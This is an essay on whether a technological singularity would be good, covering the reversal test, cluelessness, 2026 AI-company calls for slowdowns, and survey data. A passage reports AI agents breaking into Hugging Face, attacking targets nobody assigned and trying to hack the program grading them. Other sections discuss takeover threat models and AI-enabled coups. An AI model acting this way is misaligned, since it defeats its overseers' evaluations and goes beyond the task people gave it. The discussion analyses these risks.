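The strength of this argument depends on how well present conditions suit us. If the house were at −10°C, a random change of ten degrees would have an even chance of helping. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, accept the evolutionary version of the argument for some traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, but doubt that it holds in general. A taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce, but it now makes them ill. A larger brain would once have needed more food than people could reliably find, which matters much less today. Evolution also favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, even if it makes them miserable. But the argument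 works well for the air and the climate, because we know that most other conditions would kill us.

Pessimists also point out that extinction can't be undone. Suppose a good outcome adds 3 points of well-being a year for a thousand years, or 3,000 in all, while a bad outcome subtracts 5 points a year. If people can repair the damage within ten years, they lose only 50 points, and the bet is worth taking if the chance of success is more than 2 per cent. If they can never repair it, they lose 5,000 points over the same thousand years, and the break-even probability goes back up to 62.5 per cent. The size of the change matters because only a change that reaches everybody can cause extinction, and a smaller one leaves plenty of unharmed people who can help repair the damage.

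A very large change may also be impossible to try on a small scale first. One town's council could test the machine before the other 99 decided whether to buy it. If the result in that town reliably predicted the results in the rest, there would be a 60 per cent chance of gaining £300 million a year and a 40 per cent chance of losing only £5 million. The expected gain would be £178 million, compared with an expected loss of £20 million without the trial. No such trial would be possible for a singularity that reached the whole world at once.

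Optimists answer that staying as we are is dangerous too, since a nuclear war or an engineered disease could kill everyone even without a singularity. Bostrom and Ord argue that greater intelligence might create new risks but could also protect people from existing ones, including some that nobody yet understands. So we should judge the change by whether it would raise or lower the total risk. Waiting still has the advantage that people can usually change their minds later. During a ten-year delay, people whom a new medicine would have saved might die, but the survivors could still go ahead.

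### Reasons to hope for one

People generally try to change things for the better rather than at random, as when the owner of a cold house turns up the thermostat. Powerful technology helps them get what they want. If it also gives them more control over the results, a larger change might even be more likely to go well than a smaller one.

Millions of people influence how society changes, and they want different things. Nineteenth-century mill owners burned coal because it was cheap, and nobody chose the smoky air that resulted. Competition can have worse effects. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) questions the belief that evolution tends to produce ever more worthwhile forms of life. He describes futures in which it continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we would care about. This could happen even if everyone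 made the best choices they could, because a person who refuses to give up something valuable may lose to a competitor who gives it up.

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, also rejected the idea that powerful tools automatically bring good results. In its book chapter *Limits and Downsides*, the institute accepted that the technology could spread wealth and cure most illness, but said this would depend on what people did. It thought people could still be oppressed, and wars could still break out, in a world made much richer by molecular manufacturing.

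Optimists also argue that the present is bad enough to leave a lot to gain. Many people are still extremely poor, many farmed animals suffer, and nearly everyone who avoids an early death grows old and frail. A worse present lowers the break-even probability. Suppose we rate worlds from 0, where everyone is dead, to 100, the best possible, and a total change would take us to one end or the other. If the present scores 30, we could gain 70 points or lose 30, so the bet is worth taking if the chance of reaching 100 is above 30 per cent. If the present scores 80, that chance must exceed 80 per cent. People with a low opinion of the present should therefore be the most willing to gamble on a singularity.

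The break-even probability depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is. Some futures could be worse than extinction, such as one in which a permanent tyranny tortured its subjects. If the worst outcome scored −100 instead of 0, a present that scored 30 would have 130 points to lose, and the break-even probability would rise from 30 to 65 per cent. We also can't infer how likely a gain is from its size. A man who owes £50,000 has more to gain from winning the lottery than his debt-free neighbour, but their tickets are equally likely to win.

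If life would improve without a singularity, the gain from one is only what it would add to that slower progress. Governments could, for example, end much of today's extreme poverty with existing money and methods. The gain may therefore be considerably smaller than the difference between today's world and paradise.

### A test for bias towards the present

People may also prefer the present simply because it is the present, an irrational preference that psychologists call status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord describe a study in which electricity customers in California chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers used to a very reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group received. In that group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their less reliable service, and 5.8 per cent chose the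 very reliable one. Some customers may have had good reasons, such as owning a generator. But it would be a strange coincidence if most customers in both groups already had the service that suited them best.

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect status quo bias. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test is to ask them whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few of the possible levels can be better than both their neighbours, so the person needs to explain why the present level is one of them.

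The US President's Council on Bioethics expressed doubts about using medicine to extend human life, but said it wouldn't favour making lives shorter again. Bostrom and Ord ask why the present length should be the right one.

People who defend the status quo can sometimes meet this challenge. The metric system is better than American units, but the cost of switching might still exceed the benefit. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles. Others meet the challenge by favoring a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, and he seems to think that parents already control their children too much.

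Bostrom and Ord add a second version of the test for people who oppose a change because of its costs or risks. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Everyone takes a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to put more poison in the water to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the treatment when there was no poison, so anyone who would have opposed the treatment in that case needs to explain the difference.

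We can apply the first version of the test to technological progress. Someone who thinks it would be bad for progress to speed up should consider whether it would be good for it to slow down. They might say yes, or they might say that laws, schools and careers have adapted to the present speed, so a change in either direction would be harmful. If they can give neither answer, they may just be attached to what they know.

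But the test can't show that a singularity would be good. When a house is at 18°C, the test correctly suggests that either a little more or a little less warmth would be better, but it doesn't follow that the owner should raise the temperature to 28°C. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. The test also deals with one quantity at a time, and a singularity would change many things at once. Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that defenders of the present have a reply to it that the two overlooked.

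People can also have the opposite bias and like things because they are new. Bostrom and Ord recognise that their opponents could accuse them of this. A person who has spent a career waiting for the singularity may find it hard to judge whether it would be welcome.

### If nobody can see the other side

If we can't see past Vinge's opaque wall, we might think that hope and fear about the singularity cancel out and leave us neutral, or that we should have no attitude to it at all.

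Being neutral about the singularity is different from having no attitude towards it. Someone who is neutral believes that the good and bad possibilities balance exactly, so any small extra benefit, such as a free bicycle for everyone, should make them favour it. Someone with no attitude would still not know what to think, even with the bicycles.

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman raised a similar problem about ordinary actions. He objected to consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences, because we are almost entirely clueless about what those consequences will be. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves illustrates the problem with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them, and then many other people whose paths they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds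 almost certainly means they conceive a different child. Everything that child and their descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

Such effects reach more people with each generation, rather than fading away like ripples on a pond as some philosophers hoped. We also can't rely on the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose each effect makes the world one point better or worse, with equal probability. After 100 effects the total will be about 8 points from zero on average, and after 10,000 it will be about 80. Greaves concludes that we can't know whether helping the old lady will make history better or worse.

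She argues that we should help anyway, because we can still compare expected values. For every story in which helping leads to the birth of a tyrant, there is an equally believable story in which not helping does. If we give the two stories the same probability, their effects on the comparison cancel, and it depends only on the effects we can foresee.

This argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities are equally probable when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and it has a well-known flaw, which is that the probabilities depend on how we sort the possibilities. Suppose I am about to take a book from a shelf, and you know nothing about the colours of the covers. Under the principle, the probability that the book is red is one half if you sort the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but a tenth if you sort them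 into ten colours. Similarly, a singularity has a 50 per cent chance of being good if we sort its outcomes into good and bad, but only a third if we sort them into paradise, tyranny and extinction.

Greaves thinks the principle is safe to use in simple cases like the old lady's, where the possibilities mirror each other. She accepts that it fails in complex cases, where we have specific reasons to expect particular indirect effects. Some of these reasons may favour an action and others count against it, with no clear way to weigh them. The singularity looks like a complex case. We have reasons to expect more intelligent machines to discover medicines, and different reasons to expect them to help people make weapons. These reasons don't mirror each other, so we have no grounds for assuming that they balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between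 simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If so, we should worry about the old lady's case too, but we still have no reason to be neutral about the singularity.

Having no attitude seems more reasonable, and we can represent it with a range of probabilities. Suppose the evidence allows any chance of success from 30 to 80 per cent. With the figures from the earlier example, the expected value for one town ranges from a loss of £2.6 million to a gain of £1.4 million. For 100 towns, it ranges from a loss of £260 million to a gain of £140 million. Much more is at stake in the larger change, but we are no closer to knowing whether to want it.

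Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness" discusses the maximality rule for decisions under this kind of uncertainty. The rule permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every reasonable set of probabilities. In the example, it would permit the towns either to accept or to refuse the machine, so it would do little to help them choose.

The rule is more useful for choosing precautions. Suppose the towns have decided to go ahead, and an inspection would raise the chance of success by five percentage points. That is worth £400,000 a year to each town, whether the initial chance was 30 or 75 per cent. If the inspection costs £100,000 a year, the rule requires it. So people who have no idea whether the singularity would be good can still have firm views about how to make it safer. But it is hard to be sure that a precaution works. A law that slows down careful companies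 might let a careless one take the lead, and then we would again have to weigh reasons that don't mirror each other.

*Forecasting Ethics and the Ethics of Forecasting*, a paper on nanotechnology, argues that we can't have a duty to foresee the results of such transformations, because nobody can. But we can have a duty to guard against an outcome we can't predict, as a shipowner has a duty to provide lifeboats. The paper also argues that we can't know what future generations will value, which is a problem even for someone who could foresee everything else.

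### When the change alters the judge

Bostrom (2007) argues in *Technological revolutions* that a technological revolution is hard to judge near its beginning, for several reasons. Its long-term effects are unpredictable. It results from people's choices, which may depend partly on what they expect to happen. It also changes culture, and perhaps human nature, as well as material conditions, so people who live after it may judge it by different standards from those who lived before.

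In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), Bostrom suggests imagining how our moral principles and methods of assessment would have worked in earlier revolutions, such as farming, printing, the atomic bomb and the internet.

If a committee had met in Mainz in about 1450 to assess Johannes Gutenberg's printing press, its members could have foreseen cheaper Bibles and less work for copyists. They would have had little chance of foreseeing that printing would contribute to the Reformation, the scientific revolution and mass literacy, or that presses would one day print *Mein Kampf*. Had they known about the Reformation, they might well have voted against the press, since devout Catholics would have regarded the division of the Church as a catastrophe that endangered millions of souls. Many people today would count the religious freedom that eventually followed as one of printing's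 benefits.

A band of hunters assessing agriculture could have noticed that early farmers ate worse food. But they couldn't have taken account of writing or medicine, because farming made those possible only thousands of years later. Bostrom thinks the further technologies a revolution leads to may be the most important thing to look for. The physicists who worked out the structure of the atom in the early twentieth century also helped make the atomic bomb possible, though most of them didn't intend to.

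Bostrom and Ord go back much further and imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe couldn't have foreseen poetry, music or humour. Bostrom and Ord take this as a reason for optimism, since greater intelligence might bring us pleasures that we can't imagine either. But we are the ones who value poetry, and *Australopithecus* is extinct. A member of the tribe who cared mainly about the survival of his kind might have seen the modern world and thought that the change had gone badly wrong.

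LessWrong's *Technological revolution*, a summary of Bostrom's argument, notes that earlier revolutions changed how people dealt with the natural world but left human nature the same. If new technology lets people reshape their own emotions, the people who judge the results may have desires that the technology gave them.

Judging the future by present values is risky, because people who did this in the past made terrible mistakes. Two hundred years ago, many slave owners saw abolition as an attack on their property, and we don't think their opinion should have counted for much. Enslaved people already knew that slavery was wrong, but "the values of the time" often means the values of whoever was in charge.

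If we instead judge the change by the values of people who live after it, the test is too easy to pass. If a government put a drug in the water that made everyone delighted with the government, its 100 per cent approval rating would be no evidence that it governed well. A singularity that altered people's wants could pass the test in the same way, however bad it was.

It matters how people change their minds. A slave owner who turned against slavery after hearing from people who had escaped it could explain what he had learned, and other slave owners could check whether it was true. Someone who takes a drug that changes his values learns nothing from it. We should therefore trust later values more if people reached them through experience and argument than if someone installed them.

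Bostrom and Ord compare a person whose intelligence increases enormously with a child growing up. A six-year-old may think adults lead dull lives, with too much talking and not enough play, but we don't conclude that growing up is bad for her. The comparison is helpful, but a child grows up among adults who were once children and can tell her what adulthood is like, while no one has lived through a singularity.

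Even people who agree about values may disagree about whose lives count. Suppose happier and more intelligent beings gradually replaced humans, without violence. Someone who wants the world to contain as much happiness as possible would call that a gain. On a person-affecting view, we should benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, and creating happy successors does nothing for them. Two people could therefore know exactly what would happen, but one would enter it in the formula as *g* and the other as *l*.

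Some judgements should hold under almost any change of values. Parents before and after the industrial revolution wanted their children to live, so both would count the fall in child deaths as an improvement. Where values are likely to differ, it helps if people can try a change and then reverse it. A woman who takes a personality-altering drug for a year and then stops can compare her life on and off the drug without being under its influence. If everyone took it permanently, nobody could do this.

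## What do today's optimists and pessimists rest their case on?

People who call themselves optimists about AI mean different things. Some forecast that the change it brings will be good, and others that it will be good if people take certain steps. A third group has chosen a hopeful attitude because it helps them work.

Suppose Anna gives AI a 90 per cent chance of turning out well if governments and companies take the right precautions, and a 30 per cent chance if they don't. She thinks it 70 per cent likely that they will, so her overall figure is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30, or 72 per cent. Ben accepts her 90 and her 30 but thinks the precautions only 20 per cent likely, so his overall figure is 42 per cent. Anna sounds like an optimist and Ben like a pessimist, but they disagree only about how likely governments and companies are to take the precautions.

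A hopeful attitude can be reasonable even when a hopeful forecast isn't. The philosopher William James described a climber who can get off a mountain only by jumping across a gap. He will probably jump better if he is confident, so he has a good reason to be. But people watching can't tell from his confidence how wide the gap is.

### What an optimist has to show

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. In a published reply, Peter Königs points out that this is a stronger claim than that technology makes things better. A drug that lowers a fever from 41°C to 39.5°C improves the patient's condition, but he is still ill.

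Danaher argues that the optimist needs four premises, all of them controversial. Roughly, she has to say which values count, what the facts are or will be, that the good outweighs the bad when we judge those facts by those values, and that technology does much of the work. He discusses five objections:

- Values: optimists may measure the wrong things, such as wealth.
- Treadmill: people get used to each improvement and soon want more.
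- Sustainability: the gains may use up what they depend on.
- Irrationality: optimists may believe what they would like to be true.
- Insufficiency: technology can't do the work without good institutions.

He concludes that the strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible, but that a modest form based on human agency may be defensible. On this view, people can make the good prevail if they act together, and believing so makes them more likely to try. The modest form combines a conditional forecast with an attitude, and it is close to what several heads of AI companies were saying by the end of 2026.

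### The optimists' premises

Kurzweil comes closest to making a plain forecast. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to his 2005 book, he collects charts of falling poverty, rising literacy and longer lives, and argues that technology drives these trends and will speed them up. He discusses dangers, including engineered viruses, but expects the benefits to outweigh them. The long-run trends are real, but the insufficiency objection applies to his explanation of them, since literacy rose because governments built schools as well as because paper became cheap.

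Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines, so that superhuman intelligence would belong to us rather than to a rival. That would remove much of the danger if it happened in time. But it depends on connecting computers to living brains, and his forecasts about the body have been among his worst. If the machines arrive in 2029 and the merger in 2045, people would also have to live alongside the machines for sixteen years before merging with them.

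Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed optimistic case. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024, he imagines the five to ten years after someone builds what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days, and lists what would hold it back:

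- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vast increase in computing power lets us predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and governments.
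- Physical laws can't be broken by anyone.

Amodei thinks AI will get round many of these limits in time, for instance by designing better clinical trials. He predicts that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He mainly assumes that about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that better thinkers would make these discoveries ten times as often. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

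If major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues as before, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. But if each discovery must wait for slower work that now takes half the time, the bottleneck formula implies that overall progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei assumes that most other progress follows quickly from the discoveries. The CRISPR example supports him less than it seems to, because it is easy to see which neglected idea deserved attention once somebody has made it work.

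Amodei also suggests that the human lifespan could double to about 150 years, after nearly doubling in the twentieth century. That gain came largely from fewer children dying. Even if medicine prevented every death before 75, a baby in a rich country could expect to live only to about 87. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing would need quite different methods, so he is relying on the trend to continue for a different reason.

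His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, the $2,000 he gives for Africa would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's, and the calculation doesn't account for Africa's growing population.

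Amodei is most confident about health, less so about poverty, and much less about politics. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace, since it can help both sides in a conflict and is well suited to propaganda and surveillance. The essay is stronger because he argues for hope separately in each field and, where he finds no reason for it, says that people will have to fight for a good result.

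Altman relies on people's ability to adapt. In "The Gentle Singularity" he accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but expected the world to grow rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they had never been able to afford. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs.

The farmer's descendants did find new work, but British workers waited decades for decent wages, and machines that could do every job could do the new jobs too. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was reassuring readers when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman had attached conditions to his optimism. He wanted researchers first to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people really want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and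 widely available. He left out those conditions when he called the singularity "hugely positive" on a podcast in July 2026. In the same podcast, according to ABC News, he called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying".

Clark bases his hopes on science. In his lecture to the IMF, he noted that research has been getting less productive for half a century, and argued that AI can reverse this and make people healthier if they show foresight and restraint. He said drugs designed largely by AI are already in trials. That is encouraging, but roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and it is too early to know whether those designed by AI will do better.

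Clark also gave a reason why the benefits can't come without risks. When AI systems became good at writing software, they also became good at attacking it. He expects the same in other sciences, because one underlying model provides most of the ability in all of them. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't easily build one that knows enough about viruses to cure diseases but not enough to cause them.

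### How optimism became more conditional in 2026

At the start of 2026, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a warning of some 20,000 words. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He repeated that AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but argued that companies must now slow the pace at which they make it more capable.

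Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying AI's dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn from studying them during a slowdown.

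His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would try to reach an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

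On 30 November both companies added to their conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), this could mean a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. At the rate METR's task length has grown since 2023, six weeks is about a third of the time it takes to double.

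OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Altman admitted that this position did not come naturally to him. "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full. "I don't want to be a Labrador," he said, according to Business Today. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also rejected a gradual handover of control to AI.

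OpenAI thinks the best basis for its thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is a poor way to compare machines with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, though the models were far less intelligent than any adult. OpenAI would need the other tests to define "relative to people."

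The companies have changed their minds less than it seems. Amodei's 2024 essay described a world in which everything went right, and OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading companies might agree to limit how much AI's capabilities grow each year. In 2026, the companies began to apply some of the conditions for a good outcome to themselves and asked governments to impose others.

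If their optimism is conditional, its strength depends on how likely people are to meet the conditions. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI. Trump later signed a voluntary accord with the companies, and Amodei welcomed an arrangement for the United States and China to tell each other about incidents, but both agreements fall well short of what he asked for. Someone who accepts Amodei's arguments and expects governments to refuse should be in Ben's position rather than Anna's.

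Critics also doubt that the conditions would be enough. Amodei believes that the risks of building AI depend on how well people do the work rather than on luck, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The American congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, but Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might carry on.

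In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Khan recommend that governments that are still unsure prepare the means to slow AI down, through policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. They take the warnings seriously partly because more than 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed a letter asking for such preparations.

### The fear of losing control

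Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers adjust billions of numbers in an AI until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and the AI may end up pursuing something that merely coincided with high scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste of sugar but supply almost no energy.

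They argue that a superintelligence with strange aims would want energy and materials, including those that people need to live, and would be able to take them. Humanity would get only one attempt, they say, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. They conclude that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they call for an international halt.

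Yudkowsky and Soares also make a conditional forecast. They are very pessimistic about what will happen if people build superintelligence, but they campaign for a treaty because they think people can still choose not to build it.

The Hugging Face attack supports their first premise. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. According to ABC News, OpenAI said its models were looking for material that would help them complete the test. This is consistent with an AI that pursues a high score over what its makers intended. But as the analyst Brian Jackson pointed out, the agents were still working on a task people had given them, so the attack is weaker evidence that AI systems develop lasting aims of their own.

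Amodei's main dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is over their premise of a single attempt. He calls present models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and hopes to correct their faults before more powerful ones arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI too weak to take over may behave well for reasons that disappear once it is strong enough. Nobody can test this directly without building the dangerous AI, but researchers can check whether a correction made to one model still works in the next, more capable one. A long run of successes would support Amodei's view but wouldn't settle the dispute.

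Their concern is easier to defend than their confidence. The disaster they predict depends on several uncertain steps, as Nielsen's version of the singularity does, though they would answer that many routes lead to it. A reader who thinks they are far too certain that "everyone dies" may still find that outcome likely enough to support precautions.

### If the machines obey

Other pessimists worry about what happens if AI does exactly what its owners tell it. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. When the Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader who replaced soldiers and officials with obedient machines would no longer depend on anyone's cooperation.

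People may lose power even without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after people partly because they need their work and taxes. If machines supplied both, that reason would weaken. Countries that live on oil offer a rough test. Several have governments that pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. This suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place before a government stops depending on its taxpayers.

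Measures against one of these dangers can make the other worse. If only a few closely watched companies may build powerful AI, an escape is less likely, but those companies hold more power. SiliconANGLE reports that Altman worried in the summer of 2026 that frightened people would give up too much liberty for safety. By September he was naming both loss of control and concentrated power as the ways AI could go very badly, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). OpenAI adds in *Introducing AI Futures* that a world where any individual could easily harm millions of people would not strike the right balance either.

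People might also be safe, free and rich but have nothing useful to do. Amodei thinks this fear is mostly mistaken. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them. He enjoys swimming and video games, which produce nothing of economic value. He thinks meaning comes mainly from other people.

The evidence on how people fare without work is mixed. Many people enjoy retirement. But when the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, researchers found that the unemployed, with all day free, borrowed only about half as many library books as before. They were also poor, and their neighbours in other villages still had jobs, so life might feel different in a rich society where nobody needed to work. Amodei finds the economic question harder. He expects AI eventually to do nearly everything more cheaply than people, and he thinks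 nobody has yet described a convincing economy for that world.

### Taking the change seriously without cheering

Someone can accept that the change will be enormous without being an optimist or a pessimist. Karnofsky ended his series on the most important century with a "Call to Vigilance" (2021). He thought the usual reactions, excitement and a rush to act, were wrong for a prospect this serious, and described a mixture of urgency, confusion and hesitation instead. He could name few actions that were clearly helpful, and some obvious ones, such as hurrying to build AI first, might do harm. So he asked readers to put themselves in a position to help later, for instance by gaining useful skills. His advice was reasonable in 2021, but if things move fast, people who wait for clarity may find that others have already made the decisions.

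The philosopher William MacAskill thinks survival alone is too modest a goal. In *Better Futures* (2025), he treats the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and would then achieve 10 per cent of the value of the best future it could reach. The expected value is 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent.

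The first improvement is worth 2 points and the second 72, or 36 times as much. MacAskill defends the low figure for quality by arguing that a single serious moral mistake could prevent a civilisation from achieving most of what it otherwise might have. A rich and peaceful society that kept slaves would be an example. For anyone who cares about animals, a society that kept billions of them in crowded sheds might be another.

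MacAskill's result depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. Someone who thinks a world of healthy, free and prosperous people already achieves 90 per cent of what matters would find survival more than twice as important as quality. People can also agree more easily that extinction is bad than on what the best possible future would be. But MacAskill identifies a gap in the optimists' case, since an AI that cures cancer and obeys its owners could still serve a society with terrible values.

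### What researchers and the public expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023. They contacted AI researchers who had recently published at leading conferences or in leading journals, and about 15 per cent replied. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked AI experts and the public some of the same questions in 2024, and polled the public again in June 2025.

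| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Are good or bad outcomes of superhuman AI more likely? | 68% said good |
| Pew, 2024 | 1,013 American AI experts | How will AI affect the United States over the next 20 years? | 56% said positively |
| Pew, 2024 | 5,410 American adults | The same | 17% said positively |
| Pew, 2025 | 5,023 American adults | How do you feel about the growing use of AI in daily life? | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited |

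Of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. The exact figures deserve little weight, though. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and the typical answer was 5 per cent. They asked others for the chance of the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, and the typical answer was 10 per cent. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because a failure of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome.

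Experts may be more hopeful than the public because they know more about AI, or because hopeful people choose to work on it. In Pew's 2024 survey, 76 per cent of the experts also thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. Both groups could be right about their own prospects. Concern also varies by country. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. All these surveys came before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed many people's minds.

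### Does it matter who profits?

Most of the prominent optimists would profit if investors and customers believed them. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, the newsletter Faster, Please!, which favours rapid growth, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but still takes his essay seriously.

Warnings can be profitable too. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the people who build AI make themselves look indispensable when they talk about hypothetical catastrophes, and distract from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that Amodei's rules would hold back his competitors and hand inspections to people with ties to Anthropic. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes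 that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was preparing to go public.

These are good reasons not to take the companies' claims on trust. But if critics explain both Altman's cheerfulness and Amodei's alarm by the same motive, they can't use that motive to work out which of them is right. Someone with a financial interest in a prediction may still be right, and others can test his reasoning for themselves. Anyone can check Amodei's arithmetic about Africa, for example, or ask whether his list of limits is complete.

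Some people with much less to gain reach similar conclusions. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut the industry down, though they too have a book to sell and an institute to fund. Karnofsky is less independent than he appears, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

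An action that costs a company money is better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic's six-week delay presumably did the same. But sincere people can be wrong, and a company may also pause because another break-in would cost it more than the pause.

Commercial interest matters most where outsiders can't check the facts for themselves. Only the companies know how much of their research AI now does, how often their models misbehave and whether recent corrections worked. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in evaluators, who could check such claims provided they are free to publish what they find and don't depend on the companies for their income.
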